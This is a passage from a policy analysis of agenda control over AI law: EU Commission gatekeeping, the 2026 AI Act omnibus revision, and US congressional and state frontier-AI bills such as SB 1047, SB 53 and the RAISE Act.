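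Most workers have weaker protection than people who work through delivery or ride-hailing apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to give app workers rights to information about automated systems and to human review of important decisions. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that no existing EU law makes up for the lack of these rights for other workers. The AI Act does not cover software too simple to meet its definition of AI, and a system can set unreasonable targets while complying with data protection law. In an October survey they cite, 42 percent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU used AI or algorithmic management.

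### The planned Quality Jobs Act

Ursula von der Leyen announced the Quality Jobs Act in September 2025, three months before Parliament adopted its request, so the request cannot have prompted it. The committee's call for a directive in July 2025 may have had some influence. When the first consultation opened in December 2025, the act could still have become a package of initiatives, "not all of them legislative", according to Agence Europe's *AI at work, health, subcontracting*. In July 2026 the European Trade Union Confederation objected that the Commission was still considering non-binding options.

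Leaked drafts from December 2026 contain binding rules on algorithmic management. Stanciuc (2026), in *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*, gives the planned date as 15 December and warns that the text could still change. The table compares Parliament's request with the details reported in that article and in Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026).

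| | Parliament's request, December 2025 | Leaked drafts, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | A human always decides | Algorithms may not fire workers |
| Brain data | No processing of data on neurological states or cognitive activity | No AI processing to assess cognitive abilities or monitor cognitive activity, but countries may allow exceptions |
| Emotions | No processing of data on emotional states | Ban on emotion tracking |
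| Faulty systems | Workers or their representatives may ask for a review | Unions may ask for a review |
| Compensation | If a decision infringed a worker's rights | For harm from flawed systems |
| Right to disconnect | Mentioned as a gap, but no recommendation | New right across the EU |

If the Commission presents something like this, it will have met much of the request about a year after the vote. The largest retreat in the table is on brain data, which governments could allow companies to process for "specific and duly justified purposes", such as tracking stress and fatigue in dangerous jobs. Two of the three drafts that Politico saw also had safety exemptions. The drafts are undated, so it is unclear whether the Commission added the exemptions late or was removing them.

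So far, the Commission has delayed a law on algorithmic management but has not blocked one. In Parliament, 451 members voted for a proposal of some kind, but a majority had chosen not to call it legislative. Members' explanations and any recorded individual votes on that amendment would help show whether they opposed a binding law or merely thought the word unnecessary. Once the Council has a draft, governments' comments and votes will give the first good evidence of whether a qualified majority supports it. A researcher could check for capture by comparing successive drafts with the employers' replies to the consultations.

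### What Parliament can still do

The two-month deadline for challenging the withdrawal of the liability directive has passed. A successful challenge would only have restored the 2022 proposal, which the Council could have continued to ignore. Parliament can make a new Article 225 request, but it cannot easily sue the Commission for refusing, because it would have to show that the Commission breached a legal duty, and a request creates no duty to propose a law.

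Parliament can also add liability rules to another proposal on a related subject. If the Quality Jobs Act includes compensation for workers, for example, Parliament could try to make claims easier to prove. That would help employees but not the woman with the wrong credit score. The Council would have to agree to the change, unanimously if the Commission insisted, and the Commission could, within limits, withdraw the whole proposal.

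The same powers would let Parliament try to remove the exceptions on brain data. If the Commission drops the chapter on algorithmic management or postpones the act, Parliament can question the responsible commissioner and ask again. It is already preparing a related request for binding rules on psychosocial risks, such as stress at work. Its employment committee had adopted that request by September 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026).

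Parliament's repeated requests may eventually lead the Commission to propose a law, but Parliament cannot decide when. In January 2021, it asked for a right to disconnect from work. Almost six years later, that right had progressed no further than a leaked draft.

### The case for keeping some bills off the agenda

Bills that cannot pass take up lawmakers' limited time. The AI liability directive was one of 32 proposals that the Commission withdrew in October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially withdraws 32 legislative proposals* (2025). Another, on taxing interest and royalty payments between related companies, dated from 2011. When the Commission withdraws such proposals, companies and courts also learn which rules they no longer need to prepare for.

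A gatekeeper can also prevent duplicate laws. The liability directive and the revised product rules overlapped, and governments had reason to ask whether they needed both. On algorithmic management, Parliament itself told the Commission to avoid "duplication or overlap" with existing law. An office that knows all the existing rules is well placed to prevent such overlap, and the extra months of consultation may produce a better text.

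This defence is stronger for duplicate bills than for bills expected to fail. Lawmakers can ignore a bill they don't expect to pass with little trouble, as they did with the liability directive while they worked on the AI Act. Predictions of failure can also be wrong, as the Council's reversal on general-purpose AI showed. If governments change their minds about AI liability, the 2022 text is still available, but only the Commission can propose it again.

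## The 2025–2026 revision of the AI Act

The Commission's right of initiative covers changes to existing laws as well as new ones, so the Commission decides when lawmakers can amend a law they have passed. It proposed amending the AI Act on 19 November 2025, less than 16 months after the Act entered into force and before most of its duties applied.

In Brussels, an omnibus is a single law that amends several others. The Commission proposed two on the same day. The Digital Omnibus on AI was mainly about the AI Act, and the other, broader one covered data protection, cookies and cybersecurity.

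### What the Commission proposed and what became law

The Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and a year later to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. The Commission proposed postponing them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The duties would instead apply to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other help were available, and to products 12 months after. Without that confirmation, they would apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

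The Commission's proposal would have let it choose the starting dates within a range. According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), Parliament insisted on fixed dates. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), uses the latest dates the Commission's proposal allowed. Companies gained certainty, but the duties can no longer start early. Under the proposal, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that the standards were ready, the duties on stand-alone systems would have applied from June 2027, six months sooner than they now will.

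| | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in products | From 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
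| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any level |
| Registering a system that its provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules | Required | Not required | Required, with fewer details |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | No change | Machinery rules apply instead |
| Tools that make sexualized images of real people | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 unless the person consents, with limits |

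Lawmakers therefore kept some duties that the Commission had wanted to drop, and kept more control over the Commission's AI Office. Both texts put the office in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems inside very large online platforms. The Commission wanted to define the office's enforcement powers later, in an implementing act, which would have let it write the rules for its own department. Lawmakers wrote the powers into the law instead. The office can inspect a company's premises and charge daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, but it must show the company its preliminary findings before ruling against it.

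The revision did not change the duties on general-purpose models or the 10²⁵ threshold, but it removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. The Commission had offered to give up that power.

### A ban the Commission had not proposed

In early 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made millions of nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes within a few days, according to *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026). The Commission had proposed its revision of the AI Act several weeks earlier. None of the amendments listed in the proposal's explanatory memorandum concerns Article 5, which contains the Act's bans.

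Parliament's committees added a ban on "nudifier" systems, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full chamber supported the ban on 26 March. The final law also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

The ban stops companies from selling apps whose purpose is to undress people in photographs without their consent. They may still sell a general image generator if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Without those safeguards, the generator is illegal if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without much technical work. Businesses and others who use AI professionally break the law only if they set out to make such material. Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance worries that limiting the ban to images of "identifiable" people could create loopholes, Köver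 reports.

As with general-purpose models in 2022 and 2023, lawmakers could respond quickly because they were already considering a proposal on AI. However, they had to avoid giving the Commission grounds to withdraw it. A recital in the final law presents the ban as a way to clarify companies' obligations and so address "implementation challenges", which the Commission had given as its reason for the omnibus. That wording may have been meant to show that the ban belonged in this law.

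### The machinery rules

Lawmakers also used the revision to relax rules that the Commission had not proposed to change. In its proposal, the Commission did not amend the EU's machinery law and promised only guidelines on how that law and the AI Act interact.

Some factory robots have an AI component that stops the arm when a worker comes too close. Under the 2024 AI Act, the manufacturer of such a robot would have had to meet the Act's requirements as well as the machinery rules. The manufacturer now needs to follow only the machinery rules, but the Commission must add AI requirements to them through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

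If the Commission does this well, workers will be about as safe as before and manufacturers will have one set of rules to follow. But lawmakers have replaced requirements they wrote themselves with ones the Commission will write, which Parliament or the Council can reject but not amend. The consumer organization BEUC argued that the change weakens consumer protection and removes dangerous machines from AI supervision.

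For other products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and the Act's overlapping requirements can then be limited. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft among the affected sectors. Köver reports that critics of the deal saw a back door for deregulation without a new law. The law forbids the Commission to reduce the overall level of protection, but the Commission is the first to judge whether it has done so.

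Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which partly determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. A function that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone.

Parliament's two lead negotiators presented the result differently. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Arba Kokalari of the center-right European People's Party welcomed the end of duplicate rules for machines, while Michael McNamara of the liberal Renew group called it "a limited change on machinery products, with clear safeguards". Parliament had already announced in March that it supported less stringent AI Act duties for products under sectoral laws. Manufacturers thus won their largest concession from elected lawmakers, since the Commission had not offered it.

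### How the deadline changed the choice

When lawmakers passed the Act in 2024, they set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems. If they adopted nothing by then, the duties would start even though the standards were missing. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* pointed out that the omnibus could postpone the date only if it became law first.

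Rejecting the proposal would therefore have changed the status quo, because the duties would have started while companies had no agreed way to meet them. A member of Parliament might have wanted the duties to start on time with the standards ready, but by 2026 that was no longer possible. She could accept the delay along with the relaxations in the same text, or reject both. She might accept relaxations she would have rejected in a separate law, much as Oregon's voters approved large budgets to keep their schools open.

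The Commission could not exploit this as fully as an Oregon school board, because lawmakers could amend its text. The deadline put pressure on all the negotiators, and each side could demand something in return for finishing on time. Talks among the three institutions began on 26 March and broke down in late April over AI in products already covered by separate safety rules. Parliament and the Council reached a deal overnight on 6–7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have started.

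Parliament's votes fit this account. In March it adopted its own position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. In June it approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support fell by 146 votes but only 12 more members voted against, as one would expect if many members disliked the deal but did not want it to fail so close to the deadline. Some may have abstained for other reasons, so their explanations of vote would be useful evidence.

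The Commission had some influence over how bad missing the deadline would be, although it did not choose the deadline. In November 2025 it was still preparing its own guidelines on which systems are high-risk and how their providers should comply. A sole proposer that also prepares a law's application can make the status quo less attractive by falling behind on that work. Nothing suggests that the Commission did this on purpose, but its delay strengthened the case for its own proposal.

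If the standards are still missing in late 2027, lawmakers will face another deadline that only the Commission can propose moving.

### Seven months compared with 37

The omnibus took just over seven months to go from proposal to the Council's final vote and a little over eight to enter into force. The original Act took 37 and 39 months respectively.

Amending a law is usually easier than writing one, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of the deadline's effect. The second omnibus is a better comparison, since the Commission proposed it on the same day and under the same procedure. According to Rijo, it had not reached trilogue by October 2026. No duties were about to take effect if it failed. But the deadline was probably not the only reason for the difference. The second omnibus covers more laws, and members of Parliament reportedly disagreed over who should be responsible for it.

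The Commission also saved time before November 2025 by doing no impact assessment. With the original Act, revising a rejected assessment had taken it several months. The omnibus was therefore faster partly because the Commission skipped the kind of preparation that defenders cite to justify giving one body the sole right to propose laws.

### What would prove capture

Campaigners accuse the Commission of writing the two omnibuses for large technology companies. To prove capture, they would have to define a public interest that the old rules served, then show both that the new rules moved away from it toward industry and that industry's own actions caused the move.

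The AI Act's aims can serve as a definition of the public interest. They are a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. The delay reduces protection, because job applicants and borrowers must wait another 16 months before the high-risk systems that assess them have to meet the Act's requirements.

The delay will permanently affect some systems. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 would have had to comply immediately under the old dates, but now the company can keep selling it for years without complying, as long as it makes no significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Many private systems will probably lose their exemption too, because software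 changes often, but companies now have a reason to launch before December 2027.

Still, the public might have gained little from duties that companies did not know how to meet. Without a standard to follow, a company can spend a lot on lawyers and consultants without making its system safer. Some delay could therefore have served the public as well as industry, and the disagreement is about how long the delay should be and about the other relaxations.

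Several changes clearly favored business. The Commission estimated that its version would save between €297 million and €433 million. The final law also extends some of the privileges of small firms to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees. But other changes went against industry, including the ban on nudifiers, the AI Office's new powers, and fines that lawmakers added for suppliers that withhold information the maker of a high-risk system needs in order to comply. Particular provisions therefore meet the second part of the test, but it is less clear that the law as a whole does.

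### Whether industry caused the changes

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the proposals with industry's demands article by article. Both groups campaign against corporate influence. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of eight major changes across the digital package closely match the positions of large technology companies and their lobby groups.

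The match of seven in eight is weaker evidence about the AI Act than it appears, because the eight changes also include changes to data protection and privacy rules. A fair test would require a full list of what companies asked for, including the demands the Commission ignored, and a check on whether governments or small firms had asked for the same things. Distinctive wording copied from an industry paper would be stronger evidence than similar positions, because people who independently favour a delay are unlikely to describe it in the same words.

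The evidence on access is also general. The digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), which reports figures from the same two campaign groups. These figures cover lobbying on all digital laws, not only the AI Act. The Commission's memorandum mentions "a large number of bilateral meetings" with stakeholders in 2025 but does not name the participants, so readers cannot use it to link any meeting to a particular change.

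The Commission did some public consultation, although The Good Lobby implies that it skipped this step. Three consultations in the spring of 2025, each mainly about another initiative, drew 718 responses in total. A four-week call for evidence on the whole digital package then drew 513. It closed on 14 October, five weeks before the Commission published its proposals, so officials had little time to use the answers. The Commission also ran a panel for small and medium-sized companies, and 106 responded. Its memorandum describes no similar panel for people whom high-risk systems assess, such as job applicants.

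The criticism of the missing impact assessment is stronger. The Commission argued that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options worth comparing. Yet within months Parliament and the Council found several, choosing fixed dates over floating ones and keeping a weaker version of the duty on staff knowledge, which the Commission wanted to drop. The Jacques Delors Centre also describes the changes in the wider package as substantive and inadequately assessed. The staff paper accompanying the AI proposal covered expected savings and other effects but did not compare alternatives.

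The Commission prepared other omnibuses in a similar way. RegWatchEurope's *The omnibus for simplification process* examined the first six packages and found that the processes were "not always sufficiently structured and transparent". RegWatchEurope, a network of national bodies that scrutinize regulation, supports the aim of simplification, so its criticism is harder to dismiss as opposition to the policy. The study did not cover the AI omnibus, which was in the seventh package.

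The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, looked into the first omnibus after eight civil society organizations complained that the Commission had not justified the lack of a public consultation and an impact assessment, according to the European Ombudsman (2025). Anjinho also questioned an internal consultation that lasted only 24 hours, as Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman asks European Commission for clarification* reports. She examined the case together with other proposals that the Commission had treated as urgent, including one on farm policy, according to the European Ombudsman, and in November 2025 found maladministration. These cases concern proposals that came before the AI omnibus. They make it more plausible that the Commission skipped preparatory steps on AI too, but that would not prove capture, because an official may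 leave out an impact assessment out of haste as well as to do a company a favor.

The content of the AI omnibus also gives some reason to doubt that large AI companies had captured the Commission. Those companies would have gained most from weaker duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission could have proposed but didn't. Perhaps it expected lawmakers to refuse, but that risk did not stop it from proposing to drop the duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI, most of which lawmakers then restored in a softer form.

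### The other explanations

The Commission can point to public, political origins for its program. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness. Two months later, the heads of state and government called for a "simplification revolution" in their Budapest Declaration. In February 2025 the Commission set a target of cutting companies' reporting burdens by at least 25 percent, according to Rijo. It discussed the digital package with national officials in June and September 2025. The Commission could have produced much the same text without any lobbying, by doing what elected governments wanted.

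This weakens the case for capture but does not refute it. Companies also lobby national governments, as they did in 2023 over the duties on foundation models, and a general call for simpler rules does not explain why each rule was relaxed. Capture would be most plausible for changes that companies had asked for in detail and governments had not. The evidence so far makes it likely that industry influenced the AI omnibus, but does not prove that it captured the Commission.

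Some critics think the omnibus did too little for business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only gave Brussels more time. She is largely right about stand-alone systems, whose providers will face most of the same requirements in December 2027. She is less right about machinery makers, who no longer have to apply the Act's requirements directly, and about companies that launch a system before the new date and never significantly change it.

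## The United States: any legislator may propose, but leaders control the vote

Any of the 535 voting members of Congress could propose a change like postponing the AI Act's duties, which only the Commission could propose in the EU. By mid-September 2026, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None of the bills on frontier AI had become law by early December.

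### Where a bill can stop

After a House member introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to one or more committees. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A committee's chair decides whether to hold hearings or a markup, and can stall a bill by scheduling neither. At a markup, members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full House.

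Bills that get through committee need time on the floor, which the Speaker and the majority leader control. For most contested bills, the Rules Committee writes a special rule that sets how long members may debate and which amendments they may offer. The House has to adopt this rule by majority vote, but members of the majority party seldom vote against their leaders on it.

A House majority can get around the leaders with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures. It rarely works, because members of the majority party have to defy their leaders in public. In November 2025, after months of resistance from Speaker Mike Johnson, a petition reached 218 signatures to force a vote on a bill releasing the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The House then passed the bill by 427 votes to 1.

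The Senate's majority leader also sets the schedule but has less control over amendments, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress. Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a month before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so he will almost certainly have to introduce it again.

Leaders can also use their control of the agenda to pass a measure that would fail on its own. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and members could not vote on the moratorium separately. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill. Senators, who could offer amendments, removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

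### Measuring the power to withhold a vote

Gatekeeping is hard to measure from votes because bills that leaders block never reach one. A majority party may win nearly every vote because it controls the agenda, or because enough of its members agree with one another. Cox, Kousser and McCubbins (2010), in *Party Power or Preferences?*, tried to separate the two explanations by finding legislatures where leaders could block some bills but not others, or where they lost the power to block bills.

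California's legislature has a procedure called the Suspense File. At the time of the study, the Appropriations Committee in each chamber set aside every bill that would cost the state $150,000 or more a year. Shortly before the deadline, party leaders met with the committee's chair and staff to decide which of these bills would get a vote. The rest died without a vote. Cheaper bills skipped this step, so the same legislators voted on both screened and unscreened bills.

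The Democrats had the majority, and their leaders had the most reason to stop bills that moderate Democrats and Republicans could pass together, since an extreme Republican bill would lose anyway. In the state Assembly in 1993–94, center-right coalitions passed 84 (14 percent) of the bills that had bypassed the Suspense File, but only eight (8 percent) of those that had gone through it (Kousser 2010, *What Democrats Must Give Up to Restore True Majority Rule*).

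These percentages imply about 600 unscreened bills and 100 screened ones. A simple calculation gives a difference of six percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about zero to 12, so the counts alone are only moderately good evidence. Expensive bills may also differ from cheap ones in other ways. Kousser reports that the two groups passed by similar average margins (60–13 and 61–10), and that comparing bills matched by committee and type of cost gave similar results.

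Colorado provided a test when it changed its rules. In the 1980s its Republican leaders could kill bills in committee or before they reached the floor. Voters took this power away in 1988 by approving the GAVEL amendment ("Give a Vote to Every Legislator") by 72 percent to 28. Kousser reports more center-left coalitions in the next session. The finding is more convincing because Republican leaders had been blocking center-left bills and Democratic leaders center-right ones, as one would expect if each group was protecting its own side from the median legislator. Still, an election separated the two sessions, so some of the change could have come from new members or new issues.

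Gatekeeping is only part of a majority party's power. Political scientists call a party "rolled" when a bill passes against the votes of most of its members. An unsigned set of student notes, Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins*, reports that majority parties were rolled less often when they controlled the agenda but also did well without that control. The notes conclude that persuasion and party unity probably matter more.

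In the earlier 0-to-10 example, a sole proposer at 2 proposed nothing because legislators would have amended its rule to 5. A Speaker at 2 has the same reason not to schedule a vote on an AI bill. So letting every member introduce bills does not by itself protect a majority from gatekeeping.

### From a discussion draft to three rival bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and let licensed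 outside organizations check them twice a year.

Several groups criticized the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI had already started an advertising campaign in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and feared that companies would have to disclose trade secrets.

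On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced its part on frontier AI as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the bill, calls that fast for Congress on any subject. The sponsors had narrowed the preemption, cut the outside audits from two a year to one, and kept the licensed verifiers only for the very largest developers.

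Each side could therefore claim a success. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in an endorsement published by Capitol Releases. The audit changes partly met NetChoice's position, but Purser's praise suggests that they did not severely weaken the audits.

The bill's sponsors were still waiting for committee approval in September. Other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but had not reached the floor. Solender reports that on 13 September Speaker Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. Three days later, ten members from both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. In their letter, quoted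 in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), they counted "dozens" of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved. Saxena counted only the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer, while the letter's count may also include bills from earlier in the Congress or use a wider definition.

We cannot tell from this how the House would have voted. It might have passed some of the bills easily, or several might have failed. The letter is still some evidence of support for action in both parties, and it shows that Johnson had bills he could have scheduled. That same week, the House passed a bill on data centers' energy costs.

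The election changed who will schedule votes. Democrats won both chambers and take control on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). On 19 November, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy published the outline of what became the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

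Trahan meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer preempted stronger state laws. Obernolte, who had led the July version with her, is not formally attached to the new one, though Trahan has said they are still talking, according to Hashim and colleagues. In six months, she had gone from backing a three-year ban on state laws about AI development to backing no ban. The change may have lost her Republican support, which she still needs in the Senate. But she could change her text without anyone's permission, and two other groups of members could propose stricter texts alongside it.

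As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that sets safety duties for frontier-AI developers. The best known of its narrower AI laws is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A related bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but in March the law firm Steptoe listed it as having passed only that chamber.

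### The dispute over a Senate AI committee

Senate Democrats began arguing about who should handle AI bills before they took control of the chamber. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator John Hickenlooper repeated the idea on 19 November in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked for a leader with "a day-one plan for responsible regulation" and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human control.

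The Commerce Committee already handles much of this work. Its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, had published her own framework in October, with a federal role in testing models (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). If she becomes chair, she will decide which AI bills her committee considers. Hickenlooper wrote that a select committee "could complement the work of our other relevant committees", but the effect would depend on its powers. If it could send its own bills to the floor, sponsors would have a way around a reluctant chair. If bills had to pass both committees, a second committee could block them. If it could only hold hearings, it would draw attention to AI without changing who controls the bills.

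By 20 November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Whatever they decide about committees, most bills will need 60 votes. Hickenlooper expected his party to hold at most 56 seats, so at least four Republicans would have to join every Democrat. The president could also veto any bill that passed.

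### How a president shapes the agenda

The Constitution lets the president recommend laws to Congress, but only a member can introduce them. In practice, presidents can nearly always find a willing member, but they have more trouble getting a majority.

President Donald Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 shows what a president can do about both problems. In it, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. Finally, he told two presidential advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

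The order could not itself preempt state laws, because preemption generally requires a statute or a rule that a statute authorizes. But it kept preemption on the agenda after the Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026, and Obernolte and Trahan proposed their three-year preemption in June. The order may not have caused their proposal, since technology companies and many Republicans already wanted preemption.

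Presidents can also change legislators' starting point. Days before the June draft appeared, Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reports. In early December, the administration's "Super Intelligence Force" gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

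In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, these measures move the status quo. A legislator who would have accepted almost any bill over no oversight may be more selective once some oversight exists. But a president can revoke an executive order in a day, so a statute that only repeated the order's content would still make the rules harder to undo.

### Fifty more legislatures

State legislators can also introduce bills, and they have passed many more AI laws than Congress. By one count, they introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 634 and 99 in 2024. The share of bills that became law fell from about 16 to 12 percent. By March 2026, legislators had already introduced roughly 1,500 bills that year.

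Other trackers give very different totals. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures adopted across 38 states in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, counted only bills that could directly affect how private companies develop or use AI, and found 210 that year, of which about 20 had passed. A broader tracker may also include deepfake laws, studies, and budget bills with a paragraph on AI. Some trackers count a bill twice if legislators introduce it in both chambers, and they differ on whether to count resolutions and bills carried over from the previous year. Very few of the measures in any of these totals are frontier-AI laws.

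Even on the broad count, 144 laws come to only about three per state, so the states pass more laws than Congress partly because there are 50 of them. If a committee chair in Texas blocks a bill, legislators in Illinois can still pass a similar one, but a Speaker who blocks a bill in the US House blocks it for the whole country. In 2025, one party also held the governorship and both chambers in 38 states, and few state senates have a rule like the US Senate's 60-vote requirement. The right to introduce bills cannot explain the difference, because members of Congress have it too.

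### California's second attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California on 7 February 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

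In August 2024, the Assembly's Appropriations Committee released SB 1047 from the Suspense File, but with amendments that removed a planned state regulator for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Kousser wrote in 2010 that leaders often attach amendments to the bills they release, and that committee members then vote on the finished package. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16.

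Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law based on the size and cost of a model could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it had not done so in more than 40 years.

Wiener could propose a new bill without permission from the governor or anyone else. He introduced SB 53 just over three months after the veto, at first with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for public computing resources. A group of experts that Newsom had asked for advice published its final report in June 2025, recommending more transparency about how developers manage risks. Wiener then added transparency duties to his bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

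SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, its shutdown requirement and its yearly audits. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and applies its heavier duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models. SB 53 also mainly covers those models, but it requires less of their developers.

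After the governor vetoed SB 1047, Wiener could introduce a revised bill, SB 53, and he used the veto and the experts' report to work out what the governor would sign. When the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, the members of Parliament who wanted it could not put forward a revised text. The time each law took is a poor comparison of speed, because the AI Act covers far more than SB 53. SB 53 applied just under 23 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, while the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied 51 months after the Commission's proposal.

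### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The bill, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation.

New York's governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on these terms in December 2025, and legislators passed the amendments in 2026. This gave Hochul a good deal of influence over the text, even though she had not introduced the bill. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53, but it keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of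 Financial Services.

The table compares the state texts with the federal draft of June 2026.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE, as amended | Federal draft, June 2026 |
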